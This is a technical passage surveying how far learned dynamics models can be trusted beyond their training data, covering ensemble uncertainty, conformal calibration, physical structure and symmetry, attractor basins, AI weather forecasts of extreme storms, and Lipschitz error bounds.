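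The ensemble standard deviation, the square root of the total variance above, had a rank correlation with the true error of 0.61 on HalfCheetah and 0.79 on Hopper. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that it put all the points in order of error. The choice of formula mattered a great deal. Another score from the same ensembles, which compares one randomly chosen network with the rest combined, had correlations of only −0.02 and 0.22.

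Lu and colleagues also tested how well the scores detect the largest errors and, separately, the most distant points. The table gives the AUC for the ensemble standard deviation, the probability that a randomly chosen target gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-target. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Points to detect | Largest errors | Most distant points |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.79 |
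| Top 5% | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Top 1% | 0.93 | 0.90 |

The score was better at finding inaccurate predictions than at finding unfamiliar inputs, although the difference nearly disappeared for the most extreme 1%. Even a high AUC allows many false alarms when the targets are rare. For the largest 1% of errors, the average precision (roughly the share of alarms that are correct, averaged over alarm thresholds) was only 0.25.

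One trajectory of the Hopper model shows that prediction error can be high near the training data and low far from it. At one point the error spiked even though the generated states closely resembled the training data. Later the states and actions were unlike anything in the data, but the predictions were accurate. Lu and colleagues conclude that some generated samples are out of distribution yet represent accurate dynamics, and suggest that such samples may explain the success of model-based methods.

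The AUC figures compare the ensemble score with distance but do not measure how well distance would have predicted the error. Distance and error were probably related, because both tended to grow along the generated trajectories, and a spike in error often came just before a stretch far from the data. A wrong prediction can itself move the trajectory away from the data. The study therefore shows that error and distance are different quantities and that an ensemble follows error more closely than it follows distance, but it does not show that distance is uninformative.

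The distinction also proved useful in training. MOPO had limited imagined trajectories, or rollouts, to five steps because errors were expected to accumulate. Lu and colleagues found that one-step errors instead come in spikes, after which predictions can become accurate again. The average score rose from 34.2 to 49.0 when they used 20-step rollouts, the ensemble standard deviation as the penalty, and the same settings for all 12 data sets. This is good evidence for using longer rollouts in training, but weaker evidence for a safety argument, because a rollout whose one-step predictions become accurate again after a spike may not have returned to the real robot's path.

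### Stopping where the estimated error grows

*Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to decide how long each rollout should be. Its algorithm, MACURA, starts several hundred rollouts from recorded states and measures the disagreement among seven networks after the first step. To set a limit, it takes the 95% quantile of these values, averages it over all rounds so far, and multiplies the result by a tuning factor. A rollout ends when its disagreement reaches the limit, or after ten steps at most. MACURA can discard even the first step, so it does not always use predictions made from recorded states.

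The theory behind it concerns a region E where the true and learned dynamics differ by at most Δ, measured as the total variation distance between their distributions over next states. With rewards of at most r_max and a discount factor γ, for rollouts that stay in E until step T,

true return ≥ predicted return − 2 r_max Σₜ γᵗ (t + 1) Δ, summed over t = 0, …, T.

The correction grows roughly with the square of the rollout length when γ is close to 1, which is why the algorithm still caps rollouts at ten steps. Nobody can compute Δ, the true mismatch, so MACURA uses ensemble disagreement instead. This assumes that the model is accurate wherever the networks agree.

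MACURA learned faster than two earlier rollout methods on most of the simulated robots, and its final performance matched or exceeded a model-free learner's. Some of the advantage came from its exploration, since one of the earlier methods could compete on some tasks when given the same exploration noise and a carefully tuned rollout schedule. The tuning factor, a multiple of normal disagreement, also varied from 0.3 to 30 between tasks, so the same multiple does not indicate that the model is accurate enough on every task.

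On a simulated pendulum, the region of low disagreement matched the region of low error well. But when Frauenknecht and colleagues compared one random network in the same ensemble with the rest, the resulting score was low near the upright position, where the error was high. The same score had almost no correlation with error on HalfCheetah.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Penalization*, reward some departures from the data. Their method, DOSER, trains two diffusion models, which are networks that learn to remove noise from corrupted samples. One learns which actions the recordings contain in each state, and the other learns which states the recordings contain. DOSER adds noise to an action or a state, uses the corresponding model to remove it, and treats a large reconstruction error as a sign that the sample is unfamiliar.

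When the controller proposes an unfamiliar action, a learned dynamics model predicts the next state. DOSER counts the action as beneficial if that state looks familiar and is worth at least as much as the state predicted for the best familiar action. It raises the estimated value of beneficial actions and penalises the other unfamiliar ones. DOSER averaged 93.2 over nine locomotion data sets, against 91.6 for a version that penalised all unfamiliar actions equally. The gain is small, but it suggests that a uniform penalty rejects some useful actions.

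This judgement depends on a prediction whose error DOSER does not estimate. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts that an unfamiliar action leads back to a familiar state, the action passes the test. The world model in Seo and colleagues' car example made this kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues themselves list DOSER's reliance on an accurate dynamics model as a limitation.

In a one-dimensional navigation task, they also found that an ensemble often did not flag unfamiliar samples, which they count as a failure. But if the next position is the old position plus the step, as the task description suggests, the networks may have agreed because their predictions were accurate. Low disagreement far from the data would then be a fault only if the ensemble was meant to detect novelty rather than error.

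### When every model makes the same mistake

The networks in an ensemble can all make the same wrong prediction. Networks trained on the eleven samples around the bump would all tend to predict about 0.275 at x = 0.55, because a straight line fits every sample. The same problem arose in Cao and Bansal's slippery zone. More networks would not have helped in either case, because their shared training data lacked the necessary information.

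One way to estimate a model's error is to compare its output with a known state instead of another prediction of the same kind. *Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) trains a single diffusion model to predict a system either forwards or backwards in time. The test runs the model forwards for i steps, then backwards for i steps from the predicted end state. A perfect model would return to the starting state, so the gap between the starting and returned states estimates the forward error. The test requires one extra rollout but no true future states.

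Scheinker tested the round-trip gap on simulations of a magnetised fluid, with 500 trajectories for training and 50 for testing. At a fixed number of steps, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.91 and 0.98. After calibration on training rollouts, the gap predicted the size of the error to within a factor of 1.14 in 68% of cases and 1.29 in 95%. Rejecting the 20% of predictions with the largest estimated errors reduced the average error by 15%, compared with 5% when rejecting the same share by rollout length alone.

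Scheinker compared the round-trip gap with a measure similar to ensemble disagreement, the spread of results when a single trained network is run five times with different random noise. On familiar flows, the spread predicted the error slightly better than the round-trip gap did. On a vortex of a kind absent from the training data, the spread after five steps was lower than on all 50 test trajectories, so it ranked the unfamiliar flow as the safest. The round-trip gap was larger on the vortex than on any test trajectory. However, this was only one vortex, and the separation weakened in longer rollouts.

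A small round-trip gap does not prove that the forward prediction is accurate, because the backward errors may cancel the forward ones. A model whose backward step is the exact algebraic inverse of its forward step would always return to the start, however wrong it was. Scheinker gives a condition that limits such cancellation. Let μ be a number such that one backward step never shrinks the distance between two states to less than μ times its previous value. Let c be the root-mean-square round-trip gap, and let δ be the error of the backward model when it starts from the true end state. Then

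forward error after i steps ≤ √2 · μ⁻ⁱ · (c + δ).

With μ = 0.9, the factor in front of the bracket is about 12 after 20 steps and about 270 after 50, so the bound is useful only for short rollouts. Engineers must also estimate μ and δ from data. The signal was much weaker on some other systems, with a rank correlation of only 0.11 on a turbulent mixing layer, where the trajectories differed little in difficulty. None of the test systems had a control input.

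Another way to measure error is to wait for the real next state and compare it with the prediction. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on six simulated tasks with faults such as noisy sensors and stuck actuators. The prediction error of a single forward model detected the faults with an average AUC of 0.911. Ensemble disagreement reached 0.864, and a standard measure of distance from the training states reached 0.827. This ranking supports measuring error, although the task was to detect injected faults, and a fault can occur without a large model error. The drawback is that the prediction error is known only after the system has taken the step.

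### When the controller changes

The conformal guarantee requires new transitions to be exchangeable with the calibration transitions. A new controller breaks this condition by choosing different inputs and so reaching different states. An optimising controller can make the problem worse by steering towards regions where the model's predictions are too favourable.

Lu and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the ensemble standard deviation and true error. For HalfCheetah, it was 0.82 on recordings made by other controllers and 0.61 on trajectories from the controllers that exploited the model. For Hopper, it was 0.79 in both tests. The second test also replaced recorded states with states the model had generated, so the change of controller may not account for the whole drop for HalfCheetah.

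A threshold can become unreliable even when the controller stays the same. Mittag and colleagues split fault-free episodes at the point where a fault would have started, and 8 of the 15 detectors still gave systematically different scores before and after that point. A model's normal error changes during an episode, for example when a robot's foot touches the ground, so a threshold calibrated on one phase may not suit another.

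Engineers can correct for a new controller if they can limit how differently it behaves. Suppose no combination of state and control input is more than W times as likely under the new controller as in the calibration data. An event with probability α under the old distribution then has probability at most Wα under the new one. With W = 10, a miss rate of 1% could rise to 10%, and a miss rate of 10% would leave no guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove a bound of this type, with W as a factor, for the average squared error of their learned model.

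Their algorithm keeps W small by changing the controller gradually. In the drone-landing simulation, it begins with slow descents. In each round it computes an error tube around every candidate landing, discards those in which the drone could hit the ground too fast within the tube, and flies the quickest one left. It then retrains the model with the new data. The landings became faster from round to round and remained safe. The experiments replaced the proven bound with an estimate of the largest error based on the model's own predicted standard deviation. For the drone, this estimate was one standard deviation, which a Gaussian error exceeds about a third of the time.

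This reply makes the training data's support matter again. If the new controller visits a region that the calibration data never cover, W is infinite and no reweighting can help. For states just outside the data, Liu and colleagues offer a second bound, which adds a Lipschitz constant times the distance to the nearest sample. This bound relies on the same kind of premise as the trusted domain.

The more direct solution is to fly the new controller and calibrate again on its own transitions. This restores the guarantee for that controller, but the engineers have to make the first flights safe without the guarantee. If they use the results to improve the controller, they need new calibration data.

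### When the average hides a dangerous place

Even with exchangeable data, a conformal guarantee can hold while the model has large errors in a small region. In the bump example, suppose the engineer draws a large calibration set uniformly from the interval and chooses α = 0.1. The largest 10% of errors all lie between 0.5 and 0.6, so the conformal threshold is about 4 × 10⁻¹², the error at those two points. The error at 0.55 is 0.3, but the guarantee is still correct because 90% of new transitions have errors below the threshold. With α = 0.01, the threshold rises to about 0.23, which is still below the error at the centre of the bump.

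These misses may be tolerable for a controller that passes through the interval at random, but one that holds the state near 0.55 would exceed the threshold at almost every step. Frauenknecht and colleagues noticed a related problem in training, where average uncertainty did not reveal rare, very bad predictions that strongly influenced learning.

Engineers can calibrate on whole flights instead of single transitions, scoring each flight by its largest model error. With 99 calibration flights and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th smallest of these scores, and the probability that a new flight exceeds it at any step is at most 5%. A long stay in a bad region then counts as one miss instead of many small ones. The new flight must still be exchangeable with the calibration flights, and a flight that exceeds the threshold may do so by any amount.

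They can also divide the states and inputs into groups and calculate a separate threshold for each, so that good predictions in level flight cannot compensate for bad ones in steep turns. Each group then needs its own calibration data. Splitting each of the Crazyflie model's 16 input variables into just two ranges creates 65,536 groups. At 99 transitions per group, calibration would require about 6.5 million transitions, or 18 hours of flight if the samples were spread evenly, which never happens in real flights. A group that no flight has entered has no residuals, so its threshold is infinite for every α.

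## The case for trusting known structure outside the data

Engineers can often predict how a machine will behave in a region where they have no residuals, because they know some of the physics. On the third view, that knowledge is what justifies a prediction, and data only supply the numbers that the known physics doesn't determine.

### Fitting a few constants

Suppose an engineer drops a tennis ball ten times and measures how far it has fallen after 0.45 seconds, with a random error of about 1 centimetre each time. If gravity is the only force, the distance after t seconds is

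s = ½at²,

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. The ball falls about a metre, and the ten measurements determine a to within about 0.3%. The formula then predicts a fall of 99 metres after 4.5 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. By then the ball would be moving ten times as fast as it ever did in the data.

The same reasoning applies to any dynamics of the form

f(z) = θ₁φ₁(z) + … + θₘφₘ(z) + h(z).

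The engineer knows the functions φᵢ but not the constants θᵢ, and h is everything that the known law leaves out. If the model g uses fitted constants θ̂ᵢ and omits h, the triangle inequality gives

model error at z ≤ Σ |θᵢ − θ̂ᵢ|·‖φᵢ(z)‖ + ‖h(z)‖.

Unlike the trusted-domain bound L·b + e, this bound does not include the distance to the nearest sample. The sum shrinks as measurements determine the constants more precisely, even if all the measurements come from one small region. Fitting does not reduce the last term, and the existing data may not show how large it becomes elsewhere.

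For the tennis ball, h is air resistance. The ball's terminal speed, at which drag balances gravity, is roughly 30 metres per second. At a lower speed v, drag cancels a fraction (v/30)² of the acceleration due to gravity. After 0.45 seconds, drag has held the ball back by less than 4 millimetres, less than the error of a single measurement. After 4.5 seconds, the ball has fallen 76 metres, so the prediction of 99 metres is wrong by about 70 of its standard deviations. The standard deviation covered only the uncertainty about a, because the calculation assumed the law was correct.

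The linear law for a spring can fail more abruptly. Within the spring's elastic range, force is proportional to extension, so pulls of 2 and 4 newtons that stretch it by 1 and 2 centimetres are enough to predict 12 newtons at 6 centimetres. But if the metal yields at 5 centimetres, it deforms permanently and the force at 6 centimetres is lower. The force then also depends on how far the spring has been stretched before, so extension alone no longer describes its state. Although a more precise instrument could have detected drag in the short drops, even perfect measurements of the 1 and 2 centimetre pulls could not have revealed the yield point, because the spring was linear there.

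### Carrying data from one place to another

Symmetry is another kind of structure, and using it does not require a formula for the dynamics. In still air, far from the floor and walls, a drone responds to its propellers in the same way wherever it is and whichever way it faces. A transition recorded at one end of a hall while the drone faced north is therefore also evidence about how it would move at the other end while facing east.

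In symbols, let S be a shift or a rotation about the vertical axis. The symmetry is

f(Sx, u) = S f(x, u).

If the designer builds the same property into the model g, the difference between f and g at Sx is the difference at x, possibly rotated. Rotation does not change its length, so the model error is the same at Sx and x if the distance measure treats all horizontal directions alike. An error bound established in one place then holds in every place S can map it to.

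This reduces the amount of data an engineer needs. The Crazyflie model no longer needs the three position coordinates or the heading as inputs, which cuts its input variables from 16 to 12. Halving the fill distance then takes about 4,100 times as many samples, rather than 65,000 times as many.

A symmetry fails when something distinguishes one place or direction from another. Near the floor, the air that the propellers push down increases their lift, so the dynamics depend on height. A steady draught makes flying north different from flying south. Gravity distinguishes up from down everywhere, so an engineer cannot turn a recording of level flight into one of inverted flight by rotating it. Building in a symmetry that the real system lacks can be worse than building in none, because it forces the model to give the same answer in two places where the true answers differ.

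### Outside the hull but close to the data

Chemists have run large-scale tests of how well learned models work beyond their data. A machine-learned potential predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, much faster than the quantum-mechanical calculations that supply its training data. Its input is a long list of features that describe each atom's surroundings and are designed to respect physical symmetries. Many chemists had attributed the accuracy of such potentials to interpolation between training points.

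Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, checked this explanation on three data sets. In the first, the training data were 1,000 configurations of liquid water and the test data were 54 phases of ice. The second covered six chemical elements, with a random tenth of the configurations held out for testing. The third followed a flat cluster of 13 gold atoms at five temperatures. The researchers used linear programming to check whether each test point lay in the convex hull of the training set.

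With only the two directions in which the features varied most, every test point was inside the hull. With 10 to 20 directions, almost every test point was outside, even when the test set was a random sample from the same source as the training set. For four of the elements, a sizeable minority of test points stayed inside, but these were exact copies of training points. The potentials needed the extra directions to reach their best accuracy, so they were most accurate when the hull criterion classified most test points as extrapolation.

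The background section noted that new points almost never fall inside the hull when there are more variables than samples. A short argument shows that having far more samples than variables may not help much either. Spread the training points evenly through a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and put a new point at distance r from the centre. Cut the ball along the flat surface that passes through the new point at right angles to its radius. If the slice beyond the cut contains no training points, the new point is outside the hull. The slice fits inside a smaller ball of radius √(1 − r²), so it holds at most a fraction

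(1 − r²)^(d/2)

of the volume.

In high dimensions, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so r is usually near 1 and the slice is tiny. In 16 dimensions, half of all new points have r above 0.958. For these points, the slice holds at most about two billionths of the volume, so even with ten million training points it is empty at least 97% of the time. At least 48% of new points therefore fall outside the hull. In two dimensions, the corresponding slice holds 9% of the disc and would almost never be empty.

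Leaving the hull is therefore normal in high dimensions and is a poor guide to accuracy. A point outside the hull can still be close to the training data. Zeni and colleagues also estimated how densely the training points were packed around each test point, using the volume that its nearest neighbours occupied. Average force errors were larger where the density was lower, which partly supports the view that closeness to the data matters. However, the relationship varied with the material, the model and the choice of features, so a density threshold found for one potential may not suit another.

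A review of the field by Grasselli, Chong and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling*, helps to explain why the choice of features matters so much. It shows that several common uncertainty estimates, for linear models, Gaussian processes and neural networks, share the form

σ²(z) = α² φ(z)ᵀ G φ(z).

Here φ(z) is the list of features the model computes from the input, G is roughly the inverse of their covariance over the training set, and α is a constant that engineers calibrate on held-out data. This is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so a step of a given size adds more to it in directions where the training data vary little. In an example from the review, a new point is equally far from two training sets in ordinary distance but more than three times as far from one as from the other in Mahalanobis distance.

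The formula applies to the falling ball, whose only feature is ½t². With α equal to the 1-centimetre measurement error, σ after 4.5 seconds is the 0.3 metres given above. A large extrapolation looks safe here because the known law reduces the problem to one feature. But like the Gaussian process variance in the previous section, σ hardly depends on the training outputs, so it cannot be used to detect a missing feature such as drag.

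### Basins of attraction that nobody observed

Many systems can settle into more than one long-term behaviour, depending on where they start. Each such behaviour is an attractor, and the set of starting states that lead to it is its basin of attraction. The Duffing system is a simple example, with position x, velocity y and the equations

dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −½y + x − x³/10.

The system resembles a ball rolling with friction in a landscape with two valleys, and it comes to rest at x = 3.16 or x = −3.16. If an engineer has recorded only trajectories that ended in the left valley, can a model trained on them predict trajectories that end in the right valley?

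Göring, Hess and colleagues (2024) prove in *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* that one trajectory in one basin can be enough to recover a whole system if the true equations are weighted sums of functions from a known list. SINDy, a method that selects terms from such a list and fits their weights, can do this unless the trajectory itself satisfies an algebraic equation. If the trajectory runs around the circle x² + y² = 1, for example, the expression x² + y² − 1 is zero at every recorded point, so adding any multiple of it to the equations leaves the fit unchanged.

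Without a list of candidate functions, the dynamics outside the observed basins cannot be recovered in general. If the engineer knows only that the dynamics are smooth, infinitely many systems match the true one perfectly in the observed basins and differ from it by at least a fixed amount elsewhere. The narrow bump in the background section went undetected for the same reason, on a smaller scale.

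Experiments on the Duffing system agreed with the theory. Three widely used types of generic model, each trained 50 times on four trajectories from one basin, reproduced that basin but not the other. More data from the same basin did not help. SINDy succeeded only when its list of candidate terms included the cubic term.

A good local fit can be misleading for the Duffing system. Near the right-hand resting point, the Duffing equations are almost those of an ordinary damped spring with stiffness 2, so a linear model fitted there would be nearly exact for small movements. At the left-hand resting point, where the true force is zero, the same model predicts a force of 12.6 to the right, so it does not predict a resting point there.

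Göring and colleagues also tested whether generic networks retain the correct dynamics once they have learned them. They took 20 networks that had learned both basins and retrained each network 20 times on data from only one basin. The error in the omitted basin rose about twentyfold, while the error in the other hardly changed. The networks' usual starting weights also favoured systems with a single resting point. Ordinary training therefore does not tend to preserve the correct dynamics where the data do not constrain them.

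A year later, a generic method did predict an unseen basin. In *Learning Beyond Experience*, Norton, Zhang and Girvan (2025) used reservoir computers, which pass a signal through a fixed random network and train only the final linear layer. They trained a 75-node network on ten Duffing trajectories from one basin, then started each forecast from the first ten observations of a new trajectory. Of 36 forecasts from both basins, only one ended at the wrong resting point.

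Another test system was a pendulum swinging over three magnets, whose basins of attraction are finely interwoven. A network of 2,500 nodes, trained on 100 trajectories that all ended at the same magnet, predicted the correct magnet in about 67% of 90,000 tests. Simply choosing the magnet nearest to the pendulum at the end of the observations gave the correct answer in 47%.

The Duffing result depended on where the training trajectories began. When they started within 10 units of the origin in each coordinate, the network correctly predicted the unseen resting point. When the limit was 4 units, it predicted a false one near x = 1.11, and adding more trajectories from that range did not fix the error. Judging from the equations, this may be because a trajectory that starts far out has enough energy to swing through both valleys several times before friction traps it in one. Training data from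 the left basin therefore included motion through the right valley, even though none of those trajectories settled there.

These successes are consistent with the impossibility theorem. Infinitely many systems still fit the training data, and the reservoir computer happened to learn one close to the truth. Norton and colleagues say that accurate prediction far from the data requires some bias towards the right answer, and suggest that their training method may tend to produce simple solutions. That would be a good explanation of why the method works on these two systems, but an engineer could rely on it for another system only after showing that the system is simple in the same sense.

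A known symmetry would have been a better reason to trust predictions outside the data. Reversing the signs of both x and y leaves the Duffing equations unchanged, so an engineer who knew this could reflect every recorded trajectory through the origin to get valid data for the other basin. For the pendulum, rotating the trajectories by 120 and 240 degrees would do the same.

### Storms stronger than any in training

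FourCastNet is an AI weather model that predicts the state of the global atmosphere six hours ahead from the current one, which makes it a learned dynamics model without control inputs. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether it could learn about the strongest storms from weaker ones. They prepared five versions of its training data, which covered 1979 to 2015, and trained five networks on each. They tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, with Category 5 defined as a central pressure below 970 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm).

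| Training data | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | nothing | fairly good, somewhat too weak |
| Random removal | a quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | about the same |
| No strong cyclones | every sample with tropical pressure below 988 | pressure barely fell below 980 |
| None in the western Pacific | such samples from that region only | many storms there fell well below 970 |
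| None in the North Atlantic | such samples from that region only | many storms there fell well below 970 |

The random removal shows that losing a quarter of the data did not cause the failure. When forecasts began after a storm had already passed the limit, the networks trained without strong cyclones predicted that it would weaken. Nothing in their output indicated a problem, and they scored as well on ordinary weather as the networks trained on all the data.

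The reduced training data included pressures as low as those of Category 5 storms, but in cyclones outside the tropics. A check on the range of pressures would not have flagged the test storms as unfamiliar. Those cyclones did not help the networks, because different processes drive them and the relation between pressure and wind is different. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, because their physics is similar to that of the test storms. For 3 of the 13 storms in the western Pacific, networks trained without any strong cyclones from that region did about as well as those trained on the full data.

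Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed a physical law. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the pressure gradient in a tropical cyclone approximately balances the Coriolis and centrifugal forces. Within about 200 kilometres of the centre, the forecasts violated this balance whether or not the networks had trained on strong storms. The networks trained on the full data predicted intensity fairly well even though their forecasts violated the balance. The balance constrains the wind around a storm but does not determine how fast the storm will grow. Sun and colleagues attribute the failure on unseen storms mainly to the missing examples, and doubt that enforcing the balance would have fixed it.

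Conventional weather models solve the equations of atmospheric motion, which still hold when the weather breaks a record. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 73 studies in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* and concluded that conventional models generally still outperformed AI models on record-breaking events, although only a handful of the studies addressed them. The largest comparison covered about 249,000 local records of heat, cold and wind in 2020. The conventional model beat three AI models on all three kinds of record at nearly every forecast length, and the AI models fell further short the more an event exceeded the old record.

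Newer AI systems have reversed part of this result. Those three models were trained to predict an average outcome, which falls short of the extremes even when a model has learned the dynamics well. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) compared four AI systems that produce many possible forecasts with a conventional ensemble, using scores that count both missed records and false alarms. For heat records two days ahead, the AI systems scored 18 to 34% better, and their lead was larger for heat well beyond the old record. The conventional ensemble forecast heat that extreme about eight times too often. Results for wind were mixed, and some of the temperature rankings depended on which data set was used as the truth.

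Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat extremes*, found the same advantage with two AI systems. Between 39 and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the conventional ensemble, compared with 9 to 21% for the AI ensembles. Having the right equations was evidently not enough for the conventional models, which also approximate processes too small to compute, such as convection. Errors in those approximations belong to the neglected term h.

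The choice of score explains some of the remaining disagreement. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) finds that conventional models usually score better when a test includes only extremes that occurred, while AI models tend to do better when the score penalizes false alarms more heavily.

These comparisons do not refute the cyclone experiment, because a record in one region can be ordinary weather in another. Two AI models predicted Dubai's extreme 2024 rainfall up to eight days ahead, although it was about twice the regional maximum in their training data. *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes true extrapolation from such transfer between regions. In the cyclone experiment, however, the researchers had removed strong tropical storms from every region of the training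 data.

Tropical cyclones remain difficult even for models trained on strong ones. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested recent AI ensembles on 178 cyclones. The best ensemble predicted location better than the conventional ensemble for about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, but it still underestimated peak winds.

*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes another removal experiment, in which the generated storms did go beyond the training data. The developers trained a rainfall generator without the 96 most extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey. When given a storm's initial rainfall and instructed to produce an extreme storm, the generator created storms well inside the excluded range of duration and intensity. However, generating plausible extremes is easier than predicting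 how a particular storm will develop, as the cyclone experiment required.

### Grounds for calling a region simple

The main objection to relying on structure is that it seems to assume what it should prove. Lu and colleagues found accurate predictions far from the training data, but they could tell which ones were accurate only by running the true simulator. To trust such a prediction in advance, an engineer has to claim that the dynamics are simple where there are no data. A good fit to the existing data cannot establish this. The short drops agreed with free fall and the gentle pulls with a linear spring, but neither fit showed that the model would hold for longer drops or harder pulls.

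Göring and colleagues point out that a poor fit within the data strongly suggests that the list of functions lacks important terms. Adding every conceivable function to the list does not solve the problem, because the data then no longer determine the weights. Structure helps only when it excludes possibilities, and the reasons for excluding them must come from something other than the fit.

Known structure can come from a law that people have tested in many other systems. The engineer with the tennis ball does not need ten drops to show that gravity acts on fast balls as it does on slow ones, because centuries of experiments have already shown this. But those experiments do not establish that gravity is the only force that matters in this case.

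A bound on the neglected terms addresses that gap. Suppose published measurements show that drag cancels at most a fraction (v/30)² of the ball's acceleration, and that the fitted value of a is within 0.1 metres per second squared of the truth. With time steps of 0.01 seconds, the error in the predicted change of speed over one step is then at most about

ε(v) = 0.01 × (0.1 + 9.8 (v/30)²).

The simple model's error is 0.002 metres per second for a ball moving at 3 metres per second, and 0.1 for one moving at 30. A safety proof needs this kind of number, and it depends on the ball's speed instead of its distance from the data. An engineer who needs an error below 0.01 can solve for the speed and trust the model up to about 9 metres per second, twice the highest speed in the data.

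A few test measurements in the new region can also be enough if known structure limits what they might have missed. One drop lasting 4.5 seconds would reveal the missing 23 metres. If the engineer knows that drag grows with the square of speed, they can also use that drop to calculate the drag at every lower speed. Similarly, if the spring returns to its original length after being stretched to 8 centimetres, it did not yield at any smaller extension. In both cases, a single test at the extreme covers everything below it because the neglected effect can only grow with speed or extension.

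That assumption also needs support. The drag on a smooth sphere drops sharply at a certain speed as the airflow around it changes, so a test above that speed could understate the drag below it. Without the assumption, a test is just one more sample, and a narrow bump could lie on either side of it. Even a well-supported bound on drag covers only the fall, because the ball's velocity reverses almost instantly when it hits the ground.

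## What can happen between training samples

A ball about to hit the ground and a ball that has just bounced can be a millimetre apart and moving in opposite directions. Whether a model can be trusted close to its training data depends on how much the dynamics can change between one sample and the next, which depends on how wide the gaps are and how steep the dynamics can be inside them.

### How gaps widen as variables are added

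A grid with 10 points per axis needs 10 samples for one variable, 100 for two and 10^d for d variables. At one sample every 10 milliseconds, recording the 10¹² points for 12 variables would take about 317 years. Recording the grid for the 16 variables of the Crazyflie model would take about three million years.

Real data sets are far sparser. The nine million quadrotor samples that Knuth and colleagues used cover 12 variables. The twelfth root of nine million is about 3.8, so a grid of that size would have fewer than four points per axis. They used Halton sampling, which spreads points more evenly than chance does. Nine of the variables ran from −1 to 1, and three angles ran from −9 to 9 degrees. Comparing volumes shows that nine million 12-dimensional balls can cover that box only if their radius is at least 0.32. However the points were arranged, the fill distance of the whole box was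 therefore at least 0.32, about a third of the way from the middle of most ranges to their ends.

Wide gaps did little harm in this case because the model error hardly changed across them. The error's estimated Lipschitz constant was about 0.22, so a gap of 0.32 added only about 0.07 to the error bound. The true dynamics consisted of sines, cosines and tangents of small angles multiplied by the control inputs, with no abrupt changes.

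Having many variables does not always make a model's predictions worse. Across 109 classification data sets, Barbiero and colleagues found only weak associations between measures of dimension and how well models generalised. They note that real variables are often correlated, which makes the data less sparse than if the variables were independent. But their scores are averages over held-out samples, so a model can score well and still have a large error somewhere between training samples. A controller can also break the correlations by combining states and inputs that never occurred together in the training data.

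### Slopes measured between samples

The bound L·b + e holds for gaps of any width, provided that L is correct. If an engineer estimates L from the samples, the bound can be far too small, as the narrow bump from the background section shows. In that example, the steepest slope of the error between neighbouring samples is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹. Using this value as L gives a bound of about 6 × 10⁻¹² on the error everywhere in the interval. The actual error at 0.55 is 0.3, about 50 billion times larger.

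The true Lipschitz constant, about 25.7, gives a valid bound of about 1.3 on the prediction error. But the interval is only 1 wide, so this bound does not rule out any next state within it.

Drawing extra random pairs of points is of limited help, because a pair reveals the steep slope only if both points land on or very near the bump. Only about one random pair in a thousand gives at least half of the true slope. If the bump were ten times narrower, its slope would be ten times steeper, and only about one pair in 100,000 would reach half of that.

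Each added variable makes the search harder. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) analyses the worst case, a function that reaches its steepest slope at a single point. With n random samples in d dimensions, the probability that the estimate misses the true constant by more than a tolerance δ is at most

3 exp(−nκδ^(2d−1)),

where κ depends on d. Halving the tolerance without weakening this guarantee takes 2^(2d−1) times as many samples. That is twice as many for one variable and 8.4 million times as many for 12. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) shows that estimating the constant becomes harder as the dimension grows, whatever the function.

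Better statistics cannot remove the problem. Keslin (2026), in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound*, points out that nobody can estimate an upper bound on a Lipschitz constant without sampling every point, because the constant is a maximum over all points. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) acknowledges the same limit for its own estimation rule. Its estimates approach the true constant as data accumulate but do not exceed it for any finite number of samples.

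This limit also applies to the extreme value method of Knuth and colleagues. A similar method, the CLEVER score, had already failed for image classifiers. It uses gradients sampled near an image to estimate the smallest change that could fool the network. *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (2018) showed that the score can overestimate this change when the network's output varies more sharply elsewhere than the sampled gradients indicate.

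*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) suggests using this technique to estimate the Lipschitz constant of unknown dynamics from pairs in a recorded data set.

### Learning hard contact

Contact is the clearest example in real machines of such steep, narrow changes. When a foot lands or a gripper closes on an object, velocities change within a distance too small to see. In *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics*, Parmar, Halm and Posa (2021) studied how this affects learning by varying only the contact stiffness in a simulated system.

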